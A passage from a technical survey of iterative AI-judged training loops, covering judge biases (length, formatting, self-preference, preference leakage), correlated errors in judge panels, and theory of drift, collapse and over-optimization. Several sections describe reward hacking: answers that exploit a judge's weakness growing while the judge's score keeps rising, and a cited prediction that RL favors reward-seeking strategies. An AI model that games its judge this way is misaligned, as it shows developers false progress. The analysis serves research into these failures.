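| Arena Learning, 7B | Llama-3-70B | Mostly stronger opponents | New each round | 3 | 3 |
| Self-Rewarding, 70B | The target model | The target model | New each round | 2, after SFT | 2 |
| Meta-Rewarding, 8B | The target model, with judge training in rounds 1 and 2 | The target model | New sample each round | 4 | 4 |
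| AI-judge baseline in the DICE paper | The target model | The target model | Same each round | 3 | 2 (Llama), 1 (Zephyr) |
| DICE | Change in the target model's own probabilities | The target model, plus older preference data | Same each round | 3 | 2 |
| SynPO | Reward model as a filter | The target model's answers, rewritten to resemble GPT-4 Turbo's | New each round | 4 | 4 (AlpacaEval), 3 (Arena-Hard) |
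| Self-rewarding on math, whole answers | The target model | The target model | Sampled each round | 3, after SFT | 3 (7B), 1 (72B) |
| Self-rewarding on math, single steps | The target model | The target model | Sampled each round | 3, after SFT | 3 |
| R-Zero, 4B | Majority vote among the model's answers | The target model | Written by a copy of the model | 15 | 4 |
| REINFORCE on code, 7B | Running the code | The target model | Same type of problem throughout | 10 short campaigns | 6, with no steady trend |

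## How judges err and what this does to measured gains

Arena Learning relied on its AI judge for both training data and scores. To support their use of the judge, Luo and colleagues reported that its rankings of whole models were 98.79% consistent with human votes. A judge can rank models that accurately and still often pick the worse of two answers.

### Right about models, wrong about answers

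Suppose models A and B answer 100 prompts, and A's answer is better on 60 of them. A judge picks the better answer 70% of the time and errs at random. On average, it credits A with 42 of A's 60 wins and 12 of B's 40, for a total of 54. A's lead shrinks from 20 wins to 8, but A still comes out ahead, and over 2,000 prompts the judge is very unlikely to rank B first. A ranking averages over all 2,000 verdicts, but about 600 of them are wrong, and a developer who turns the verdicts into preference pairs trains on those errors too.

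A second judge is also right 70% of the time, but its errors all favor B because B writes longer answers. It gives B all 40 of the battles B should win and 30 of those A should win, so B wins 70 to 30. More battles only make this wrong ranking look more certain. In training, the first judge's random errors mostly weaken the signal, while the second judge's errors all push the model toward longer answers.

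In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following over several turns, three AI judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but agreed only moderately on single items. They gave the same verdict on 94–96% of items, but each judge passed about 90% of the items, so two judges would agree on about 85% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the closest pair of judges, that is (0.945 − 0.85)/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.63.

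Judges can also rank models wrongly. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine models, each in both orders, and compared the verdicts with the human votes. Agreement on single battles was low, as they had predicted. They had also predicted that the judges would still rank the models much as voters did, but the judges did not. The last column of the table covers the 23 pairs of models that human votes clearly separated.

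| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Rank correlation with human ranking | Pairs right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 / 2 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 / 2 / 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 / 7 / 9 |

The kappas somewhat understate how well the judges performed. Han and Kim kept only battles in which the voter picked a winner, but the judges could call a tie and did so in 12–22% of battles. Each battle also has only one vote, from a person who may have chosen badly. The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did, which could mean they weigh correctness more heavily than presentation. Luna ran with reasoning turned off.

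The difference from WizardArena probably comes mostly from the models compared. WizardArena ranked everything from Llama-2-13B to GPT-4o, and a judge can make many errors and still rank models that far apart correctly. Han and Kim's nine were leading models of 2025, close enough that voters could not clearly separate 10 of the 33 pairs. The comparisons in a training loop are often closer still, since both answers may come from the same model. A good record at ranking whole models is therefore a poor reason to choose a judge for training. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that the judges best at ranking whole models are often not the best at comparing individual answers.

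### Telling bias from noise

Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably rank two models in the same order as the voters. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs took 50 or more human votes. So where these two judges agreed with the public, their verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. Even with 100 verdicts, Sonnet, Opus and Luna did not reliably match the voters' order on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively. This suggests that random errors were not the only problem, because more verdicts should have helped with those.

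Repeating the question doesn't help much either. When Han and Kim had Flash-Lite judge 500 battles three times each, it gave the same verdict on each battle every time, so its disagreements with voters can't come from variation between runs.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which measures particular biases. The researchers started with pairs of answers that people had compared. For most biases, a language model rewrote both answers, adding a superficial feature such as length, confident wording or attractive formatting to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. For others, the researchers kept the answers' wording but changed their order or added a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse one. A stronger model then checked the rewritten pairs and discarded any in which the better answer no longer seemed better.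 That left 4,504 pairs covering 12 biases.

The table shows, for five of the 18 judges, the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong after the alteration. The last two columns count verdicts that changed in either direction, across all 12 biases (nine for the reward model).

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Order | All biases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
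| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama), a reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |

A judge that was merely inconsistent would change its verdict about equally often in each direction. GPT-3.5 went from right to wrong nine times as often as the reverse, which noise can't explain. For Claude, the two directions nearly balance, and the alterations lowered its overall accuracy by only 2 points, so its 10.2% is mostly instability. For the Skywork reward model, chance could explain the small imbalance. Balanced totals can still include a strong bias of one kind. A reward model can also be biased without changing its verdict, which matters because PPO trains on the scores. Skywork's average score lead for the better answer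 fell from 9.15 to 8.54.

A developer can't tell from a reward model's accuracy on unaltered pairs how easily the alterations will overturn its correct verdicts. Another Llama-based reward model was as accurate as Skywork on the unaltered pairs (83.1% against 83.0%), but the alterations overturned 23.3% of its correct verdicts, twice Skywork's rate.

The direction of a bias differs from one judge to the next. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared five judges, all from 2025 or earlier, and found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 mildly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Formatting affected all five more than the order of the answers did. On Soumik's scale, style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of marked-up text over plain prose, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. Changing the judge can therefore change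 what a model learns from the loop, even if the two judges are equally accurate.

### Judges and their own answers

A judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one. To separate bias from quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders.

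The bias is the rate at which a model picks its own answer in both orders, minus the rate at which it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote both answers. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19.3% of the time against 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favored themselves, nine significantly favored others, and three showed no clear bias. Of the thirteen models that could recognize the better answer at least 80% of the time when the gap between answers was large, ten still had a bias of at least 0.08 in one direction or the other.

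The baseline corrects for judges that answer by position, but not for a judge's general preference for the style it writes in. A model that favors long answers and writes them will often choose its own, even if it doesn't favor them for being its own. The definition of equal quality also depends on two AI judges whose scores correlated at only 0.66, although human experts agreed with the resulting labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

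Other tests suggest that pure self-preference is often small. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) note that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, and would have chosen another model's wrong answer too. They estimate that accounting for this could cut the measurement error by 89.6%. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on tasks with checkable instructions and found little or no self-preference. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. But *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with expert human ratings of answers from nine models and found favoritism toward a judge's own answers and those of its family.

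In Han and Kim's data, judges often, but not always, favored models from their own company. Human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the newer Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Anthropic's Haiku rated the company's models lower than voters did, and OpenAI's Luna rated them much higher.

How much a judge's favoritism matters depends on the training loop. In Self-Rewarding, the judge wrote both answers in every pair, so favoritism toward its own answers could not decide between them, though a preference for its usual style still could. In battles between different models, a judge that overrates the target model's answers keeps that model's losses out of the SFT data, and one that underrates them adds unneeded examples to imitate.

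### Judges and the models they taught

A model trained on another model's answers picks up some of its style, and the teacher may then favor the student's answers when judging them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a pretrained model on each set of answers, then had the three students compete in pairs with the teachers as judges.

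For each student, the leakage score compares the win rate $a$ that its own teacher gives it with the win rate $b$ from the rival's teacher:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

The score for a pair of students is the average of the two students' scores. If each student wins 62% of the time under its own teacher and 38% under the other, the pair scores 24%. Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6%, almost the same as in this example. Students of Llama and Gemini scored 16.4%. Students of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1%, which could mean that neither teacher was biased or that both had the same bias, because the score only detects differences between judges.

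Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, and the training method, using the students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| What changed | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge is the teacher, SFT | 23.6% |
| Teacher is itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Judge is an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 for GPT-4o | 2.8% |
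| Judge is the teacher, but taught through DPO verdicts | 5.2% |

The judges could not recognize their own students' answers better than chance. But a small classifier identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions.

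DPO caused much less preference leakage than SFT, which is reassuring for loops that use only the judge's verdicts. But Li and colleagues ran only one round of DPO, and a loop would apply the same judge's preferences in every round.

Leakage may also have inflated the scores of Arena Learning's larger model on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, because it imitated GPT-4 models and was judged by GPT-4 models. That would help explain why it beat Mistral's own chat version on those benchmarks but not on tests with fixed answers. However, a score of 8.9% for close relatives suggests that leakage accounts for only part of its large leads. SynPO's models have the same problem, since they learned from GPT-4 Turbo and were also judged by GPT-4 models.

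### Length bias over three rounds

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, show how a preference for long answers builds up over repeated rounds of training. Starting from a version of OpenChat-3.5, they ran three rounds of DPO. The first used existing pairs of answers. In the second and third, the latest model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a reward model, Starling-RM-34B, picked the winner. The Meta-Rewarding researchers suspected this reward model of favoring long answers.

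The first round made the average answer about 1.5 times as long as the starting model's. After two more rounds, it was about 4 times the starting length and nearly 3 times the length of GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting answers as full of meaningless repetition. Each round used the previous model as its reference, so in later rounds the KL penalty kept the model close to one that was already wordy.

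| Model | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no length penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, length penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

Between rounds one and three without a penalty, the raw win rate rose by 27 points and the length-controlled rate by 16, so about two-fifths of the apparent gain disappears after correcting for length. (The paper's text gives the length-controlled rate as 12%, but its table gives 45.5%, and 12 points is the gap between the raw and length-controlled rates.) Judged only by its raw AlpacaEval rate, the model would have appeared to overtake GPT-4. The extra rounds lowered its score on Arena-Hard.

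The remedy adds the difference in length to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]+\alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.02, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 2 to the sum before training begins. The loss is therefore already low, and the pair starts with a weight of 0.12 in the update instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the pair starts with a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

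Liu and colleagues applied the penalty in rounds two and three, and the average length stayed close to GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%. But three rounds with the penalty still scored slightly below one round of plain DPO on Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% at the start to 65.8%. The penalty kept length bias from growing, but it is unclear whether the remaining gain was real, because GPT-4 both produced the rankings used to train the reward model and judged the test.

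### What the remedies remove and leave

Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias, but it doubles the judging and loses some data, since Han and Kim's judges were inconsistent on 11–21% of battles. Swapping doesn't remove biases of length, style or authorship, because these don't depend on the order of the answers.

Scoring by separate criteria can reduce self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four strongly self-favoring judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but by 69.9% for LongCat and much less for the other three. Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not reduce leakage, while adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

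Testing with a different judge can expose preferences specific to the training judge. In Han and Kim's study, requiring a second judge to agree removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions, but it left only 8 of the 23 comparisons with any conclusion. It also didn't help with the two best judges, which both made the same single mistake. Agreement between two judges therefore doesn't show whether both are right or both share an error.

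Judges are likely to share errors because their developers pretrain them on overlapping web text, which contains the same misconceptions, and often post-train them on similar human preferences or on one another's answers. Suppose two judges each err on 30% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9% of pairs, and they would be wrong on 16% of the pairs on which they agree. With a correlation of 0.39 between their errors, those figures would rise to 17% and 23%. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree would then cut the error rate by less than a quarter, instead of nearly half.

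The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labeled each item. For $k$ judges with an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

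Adding more such judges could never raise the panel above the equivalent of 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People may also have disagreed on some of these items, since the datasets contain many ambiguous cases. But Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in effective votes, and a test on preference pairs again gave about two. A panel does protect a developer from relying on the worst judge alone.

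Retraining the judge appears more effective. Zhou and colleagues trained judges on pairs in which the worse answer had a tempting feature. For a Llama reward model, the share of correct verdicts overturned by JudgeBiasBench's alterations fell from 31.2% to 9.3%, while accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 79.8% to 77.2%. The retrained model was more accurate on the altered pairs (83.7%) than on the originals. In both the training data and the test, the added stylistic features nearly always belonged to the worse answer, so the model may have learned to mark down length, confidence and formatting instead of ignoring them. A language model repeatedly trained with such a judge could drift toward terse, plain and hesitant answers, and the benchmark would not detect it. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by training a language model against their judges.

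Human spot checks provide evidence that doesn't depend on any model's preferences, but a small random sample can miss a bias. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. At that rate, a judge as good as another person would still disagree with a human checker on about 54 of 200 pairs, with a standard error of about 6. A bias that spoiled a further 5% of verdicts would add 10 disagreements, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. Checking only the pairs in which the judge chose a much longer or more heavily formatted answer would reveal a bias toward length or formatting far sooner, but only if somebody already suspected it. Human checks also won't expose a preference that people share with the judge, because their votes will support it.

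## What theory predicts about improvement, drift and collapse

If a judge slightly overrates some style, one round of training makes that style slightly more common. In later rounds the effect could level off or build up. A short calculation shows which happens in an idealized loop where the judge never changes.

### An unchanging judge over many rounds

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model under a KL penalty is the reference model tilted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is now the judge's score. Suppose that every round reaches this optimum and uses the previous round's finished model as its reference. Round one gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\propto$ means "proportional to". Round two multiplies by the same factor again, and after $t$ rounds

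$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reference model is updated every round, $t$ rounds with a penalty coefficient of $\beta$ would produce exactly the same model as a single round with $\beta/t$. Three rounds at $\beta=0.3$ therefore equal one round at 0.1, even though the developers never changed the penalty. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, reach the same formula for tasks with checkable answers. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes the choice of reference model as a choice of goal. Training with a fixed reference optimizes for the best model near the starting one, while updating the reference every round in effect maximizes the score with no penalty.

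Suppose half of a model's answers use a style that doesn't affect their quality, and the judge overrates those answers by 0.15 points. With $\beta$ at 0.3, each round multiplies the odds of the style by $\exp(0.5)$, or 1.65. Its share rises from 50% to 62%, 73% and 82% over the first three rounds, and passes 99% in the tenth. If every round restarts from the first model and also uses it as the reference, the share is 62% after every round.

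In this idealized setting, the optimum depends on the reference model, not on where training begins. A fresh copy of the first model, trained with the round-two model as its reference, would therefore still end at 82%. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the starting point probably matters too.

If a style starts at only 1% of answers, the same bias brings it to 4% after three rounds and 60% after ten. An experiment with three or four rounds could easily miss a habit that would dominate a longer loop.

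Developers can also anchor the model partly to its starting point. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a blend of the first model and the current one as the reference, which gives the update

$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,\exp(A/\beta)$$

where $A$ is the answer's advantage and $\alpha$ is the weight on the first model. If the scores stay fixed, the factor $t/\beta$ in the $t$-round formula gives way to a sum that levels off at $1/(\alpha\beta)$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the style in the example reaches 62%, 68% and 71%, and never passes 73%. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, its ceiling is 99%, so a weak anchor delays the drift without doing much to limit it.

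### Improvement followed by decline

Repetition also strengthens whatever the judge gets right. Suppose 79.9% of a model's answers are ordinary and the judge scores them 0, while 20% are good and get 0.3. The remaining 0.1% are bad, but they exploit a weakness in the judge and get 0.6. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the formula gives:

| Round | Ordinary | Good | Exploits the judge | Average score from the judge |
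|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 59.2% | 40.3% | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 63.4% | 2.3% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 15.3% | 77.0% | 7.7% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 74.3% | 20.3% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 56.5% | 41.9% | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 33.0% | 66.6% | 0.50 |

The share of good answers peaks in round three, while the judge's average score rises in every round. A developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. This is over-optimization, and it can happen even when the judge, the prompts and the training method stay the same.

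These numbers are illustrative, so the peak in round three has no special meaning. If the exploiting answers were ten times rarer at the start, the decline would start about two rounds later.

Anchoring every round to the first model would keep the results at the round-one row, where the exploit stays rare but most of the gain is missed. In this idealized setting, a developer could reach any row in a single round by lowering $\beta$, so repeating rounds has no advantage over weakening the penalty.

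In practice, repetition helps because the model trains on sampled answers, and each round makes good answers more likely to appear in the next round's samples. According to Shu and colleagues' analysis, if the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it takes on the order of a thousand samples to train a model that usually solves it. Extra passes over stored answers can't supply a solution that the samples missed. More rounds can't raise the probability of an answer that starts at zero, whatever its score, because the update only multiplies existing probabilities. Such an answer has to come from outside the model, for example from a stronger opponent.

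An experiment also casts doubt on the exact equivalence. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the reference model during training gave significantly higher true reward than lowering $\beta$. They argue that resets lead training toward flat optima, where small changes to the model barely change the score, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. Their proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, but text is discrete. It also doesn't rule out a flat optimum where the score is wrong, which a judge's consistent preference for long answers could well produce.

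Arena Learning only partly fits the formula. Within a round, DPO and PPO both push the model toward the same judge's preferences, so their effects add up. Restarting from the pretrained model weakens that buildup across rounds, but the formula has no term for the old verdicts that stay in the data.

### Traits that spread without the judge favoring them

A trait can become more common even if the judge is indifferent to it. Let $s(x,y)$ measure the trait, for example 1 if an answer has headings and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega=\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t$ be the factor by which one update changes an answer's probability. The average of $\omega$ under the old model is 1, so the change in the trait's average is

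$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[s]-\mathbb{E}_t[s]=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}_t[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega,s)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. For the KL-penalized update, $\omega$ is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, and for small steps the change in the trait is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_t(r,s)/\beta$. The trait therefore grows if it tends to appear in answers that score well, whatever the reason.

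Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive this result for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and note that it is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. They compare the effect to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

Suppose half of a model's answers have headings. Of those, 60% are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. The judge scores correct answers 0.3 points higher and gives no points for headings. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the share of answers with headings rises to 55%, 58% and 59% over three rounds. The share can't pass 60%, because once nearly all answers are correct, answers with headings no longer score higher on average. A judge that also gave points for headings would push their share toward 100%.

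This ceiling assumes that training can adjust every answer separately. A network applies what it learns on some prompts to others, so a trait can spread to prompts where it does harm. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. Most versions of the training prompts included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test when at least half of the training suggestions were right, but not when 10% or 25% were right or when the training prompts included no suggestions.

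With four options, copying a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing. When the suggestion is right 50% of the time, copying beats guessing on average, and a model this small probably found it easier to learn than arithmetic. In an AI-judged loop, a model could similarly learn from hard questions that long answers win, then write long answers to easy questions.

The measured changes matched the equation to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means following every wrong suggestion. But computing $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can account for changes but not forecast them. In another test, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on math. A feature's correlation with reward at the start generally predicted whether it would rise or fall, but not by how much. The researchers suggest monitoring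 unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward, but this works only for traits that someone measures.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

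Fresh prompts may keep a model from exhausting what it can learn from a small set of questions. But if this holds for AI-judged loops, training on them also favors habits that please the judge on every prompt over skills that help on only a few. Suppose a skill adds 1 point to the score on 2% of prompts, while a habit that pleases the judge adds 0.1 points on every prompt. Averaged over all prompts, the habit adds five times as much as the skill.

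### A guarantee for self-rewarding

In a self-judging loop, the scores change along with the model, so the $t$-round formula no longer applies. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a guarantee for one such loop. Their reward is not a verdict. It is the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer, so an answer scores well if the model was already likely to write it. Putting this reward into the one-round solution gives

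$$\pi_{t+1}\ \propto\ \pi_t\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log \pi_t}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises the probabilities to a power and rescales them to sum to 1. With $\beta$ at 1, an answer that starts at 60%, with one alternative at 40%, rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong.

The guarantee concerns how often the model remains unsure of its own favorite answer. Let $U_T$ be the share of prompts on which, after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of answers each, the model gives its favorite a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem limits this share through a lasting part $S$ and a fading part $F_T$:

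$$U_T\ \lesssim\ \frac{S+F_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad F_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer, so it is large when the model has low confidence. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability of the model's most likely answer on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero, that the KL penalty is weak, and that the network can represent the ideal model.

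Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a poor starting model fades exponentially, because $F_T$ shrinks every round. They connect this with experiments in which gains were large at first and then leveled off. But their definition of $c$ also covers the starting model, so $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. This makes $S$ at least as large as $F_T$ from the start, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound.

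The bound is also loose at realistic sizes. If a model gives each token of its favorite 100-token answer a 90% probability, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 pairs per round, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is already 1.9 before dividing by $\gamma$ and $\delta$. Unless $\gamma$ is large, the bound exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict the probability at all.

The larger limitation is that the theorem concerns confidence, so a model that becomes certain of a false claim fully satisfies it. The theorem also doesn't cover loops like Self-Rewarding, where the model scores answers by following written instructions, or battles in which an outside judge compares the model with others.

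*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) informally illustrates self-judging without an external check. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and trained on those scores for 600 steps. All 60 runs began with the same model, but each ended up somewhat different. Some models wrote that they had feelings, one produced hyphenated word salad, and one wrote that its own answer deserved full marks. This was a toy project and most of its prompts were about the model itself, but the results fit the idea that self-reward amplifies whichever kind of answer first gains a small lead.

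### Sharpening, and the gap between writing and checking

Making a model more confident can still make it better. *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes self-improvement as moving probability toward the answers that the model rates highest. This can help because a model that writes one token at a time doesn't always find those answers. Suppose it gives the opening word "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40%. "Yes" leads to two equally likely answers, at 30% each, while "No" leads to only one, at 40%. If the model chooses the most likely word at each step, it starts with "Yes" and misses the most likely answer. Training can correct this without new information, but quality improves only if the model rates better answers higher.

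*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures the generation-verification gap, which is the rise in average quality when a model filters or reweights its answers using its own checks. Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, and its checks accept 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 64% are correct, so the gap is 24 percentage points.

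Further gains depend on the kind of errors the checks make. If errors are random and the checks stay as good as before, training on accepted answers could raise accuracy to 64% in the first round, then to 83% and 93% in the next two. But if the model accepts the same wrong answers every time, those are the only wrong answers left after the first round, so the checks accept everything and accuracy stays at 64%. Real loops are probably closer to the second case, because repeated verdicts from one judge tend to be consistent, as Han and Kim found with Flash-Lite.

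Song and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. The gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, and the models became less likely to find a correct answer even when given many attempts. The researchers found little or no gap on factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it.

When an outside judge replaces the model's own checks, the gap depends on what the judge can recognize that the target model can't yet write reliably. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and ranks sources of feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. It reports stronger improvement where the feedback is more reliable. However, the studies differ widely, and tasks that a program can check may be easier to improve on for other reasons. The gap matters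 less when the opponents are stronger than the target model, because the target model can learn from their better answers even if the judge adds little.

### Model collapse without a judge

The best-known theory of collapse comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which studied generations of models that each train on text from the one before, with no judge involved. Sampling loses rare content first. If a phrase appears in 1% of texts and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains it. A model that learns only from those texts then has no example of the phrase to learn from, so it is unlikely to produce it.

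A mathematical proof shows that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the spread eventually shrinks to zero and the center wanders away from the original. In an experiment with a small language model, later generations got worse at predicting real text, but keeping 10% of the original data made the damage minor.

These assumptions fit an Arena Learning-style loop badly because its prompts don't come from the target model, a judge selects the answers, and most winning answers come from opponents that the loop doesn't retrain. R-Zero fits them better because copies of one model write both the questions and the answers, although voting adds a form of selection.

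Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, reply that the damage comes from throwing away old data. They compare two policies in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If new data join the old, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) times the error after one generation. They found the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

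*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can hold, since an error can stay bounded without shrinking.

Arena Learning and SynPO both accumulate data, as the reply recommends. But the older data in these loops are also largely AI-written, so they don't provide the base of real data that the theory assumes. The regression result also assumes that each generation's error is random noise, but a judge's bias is not random.

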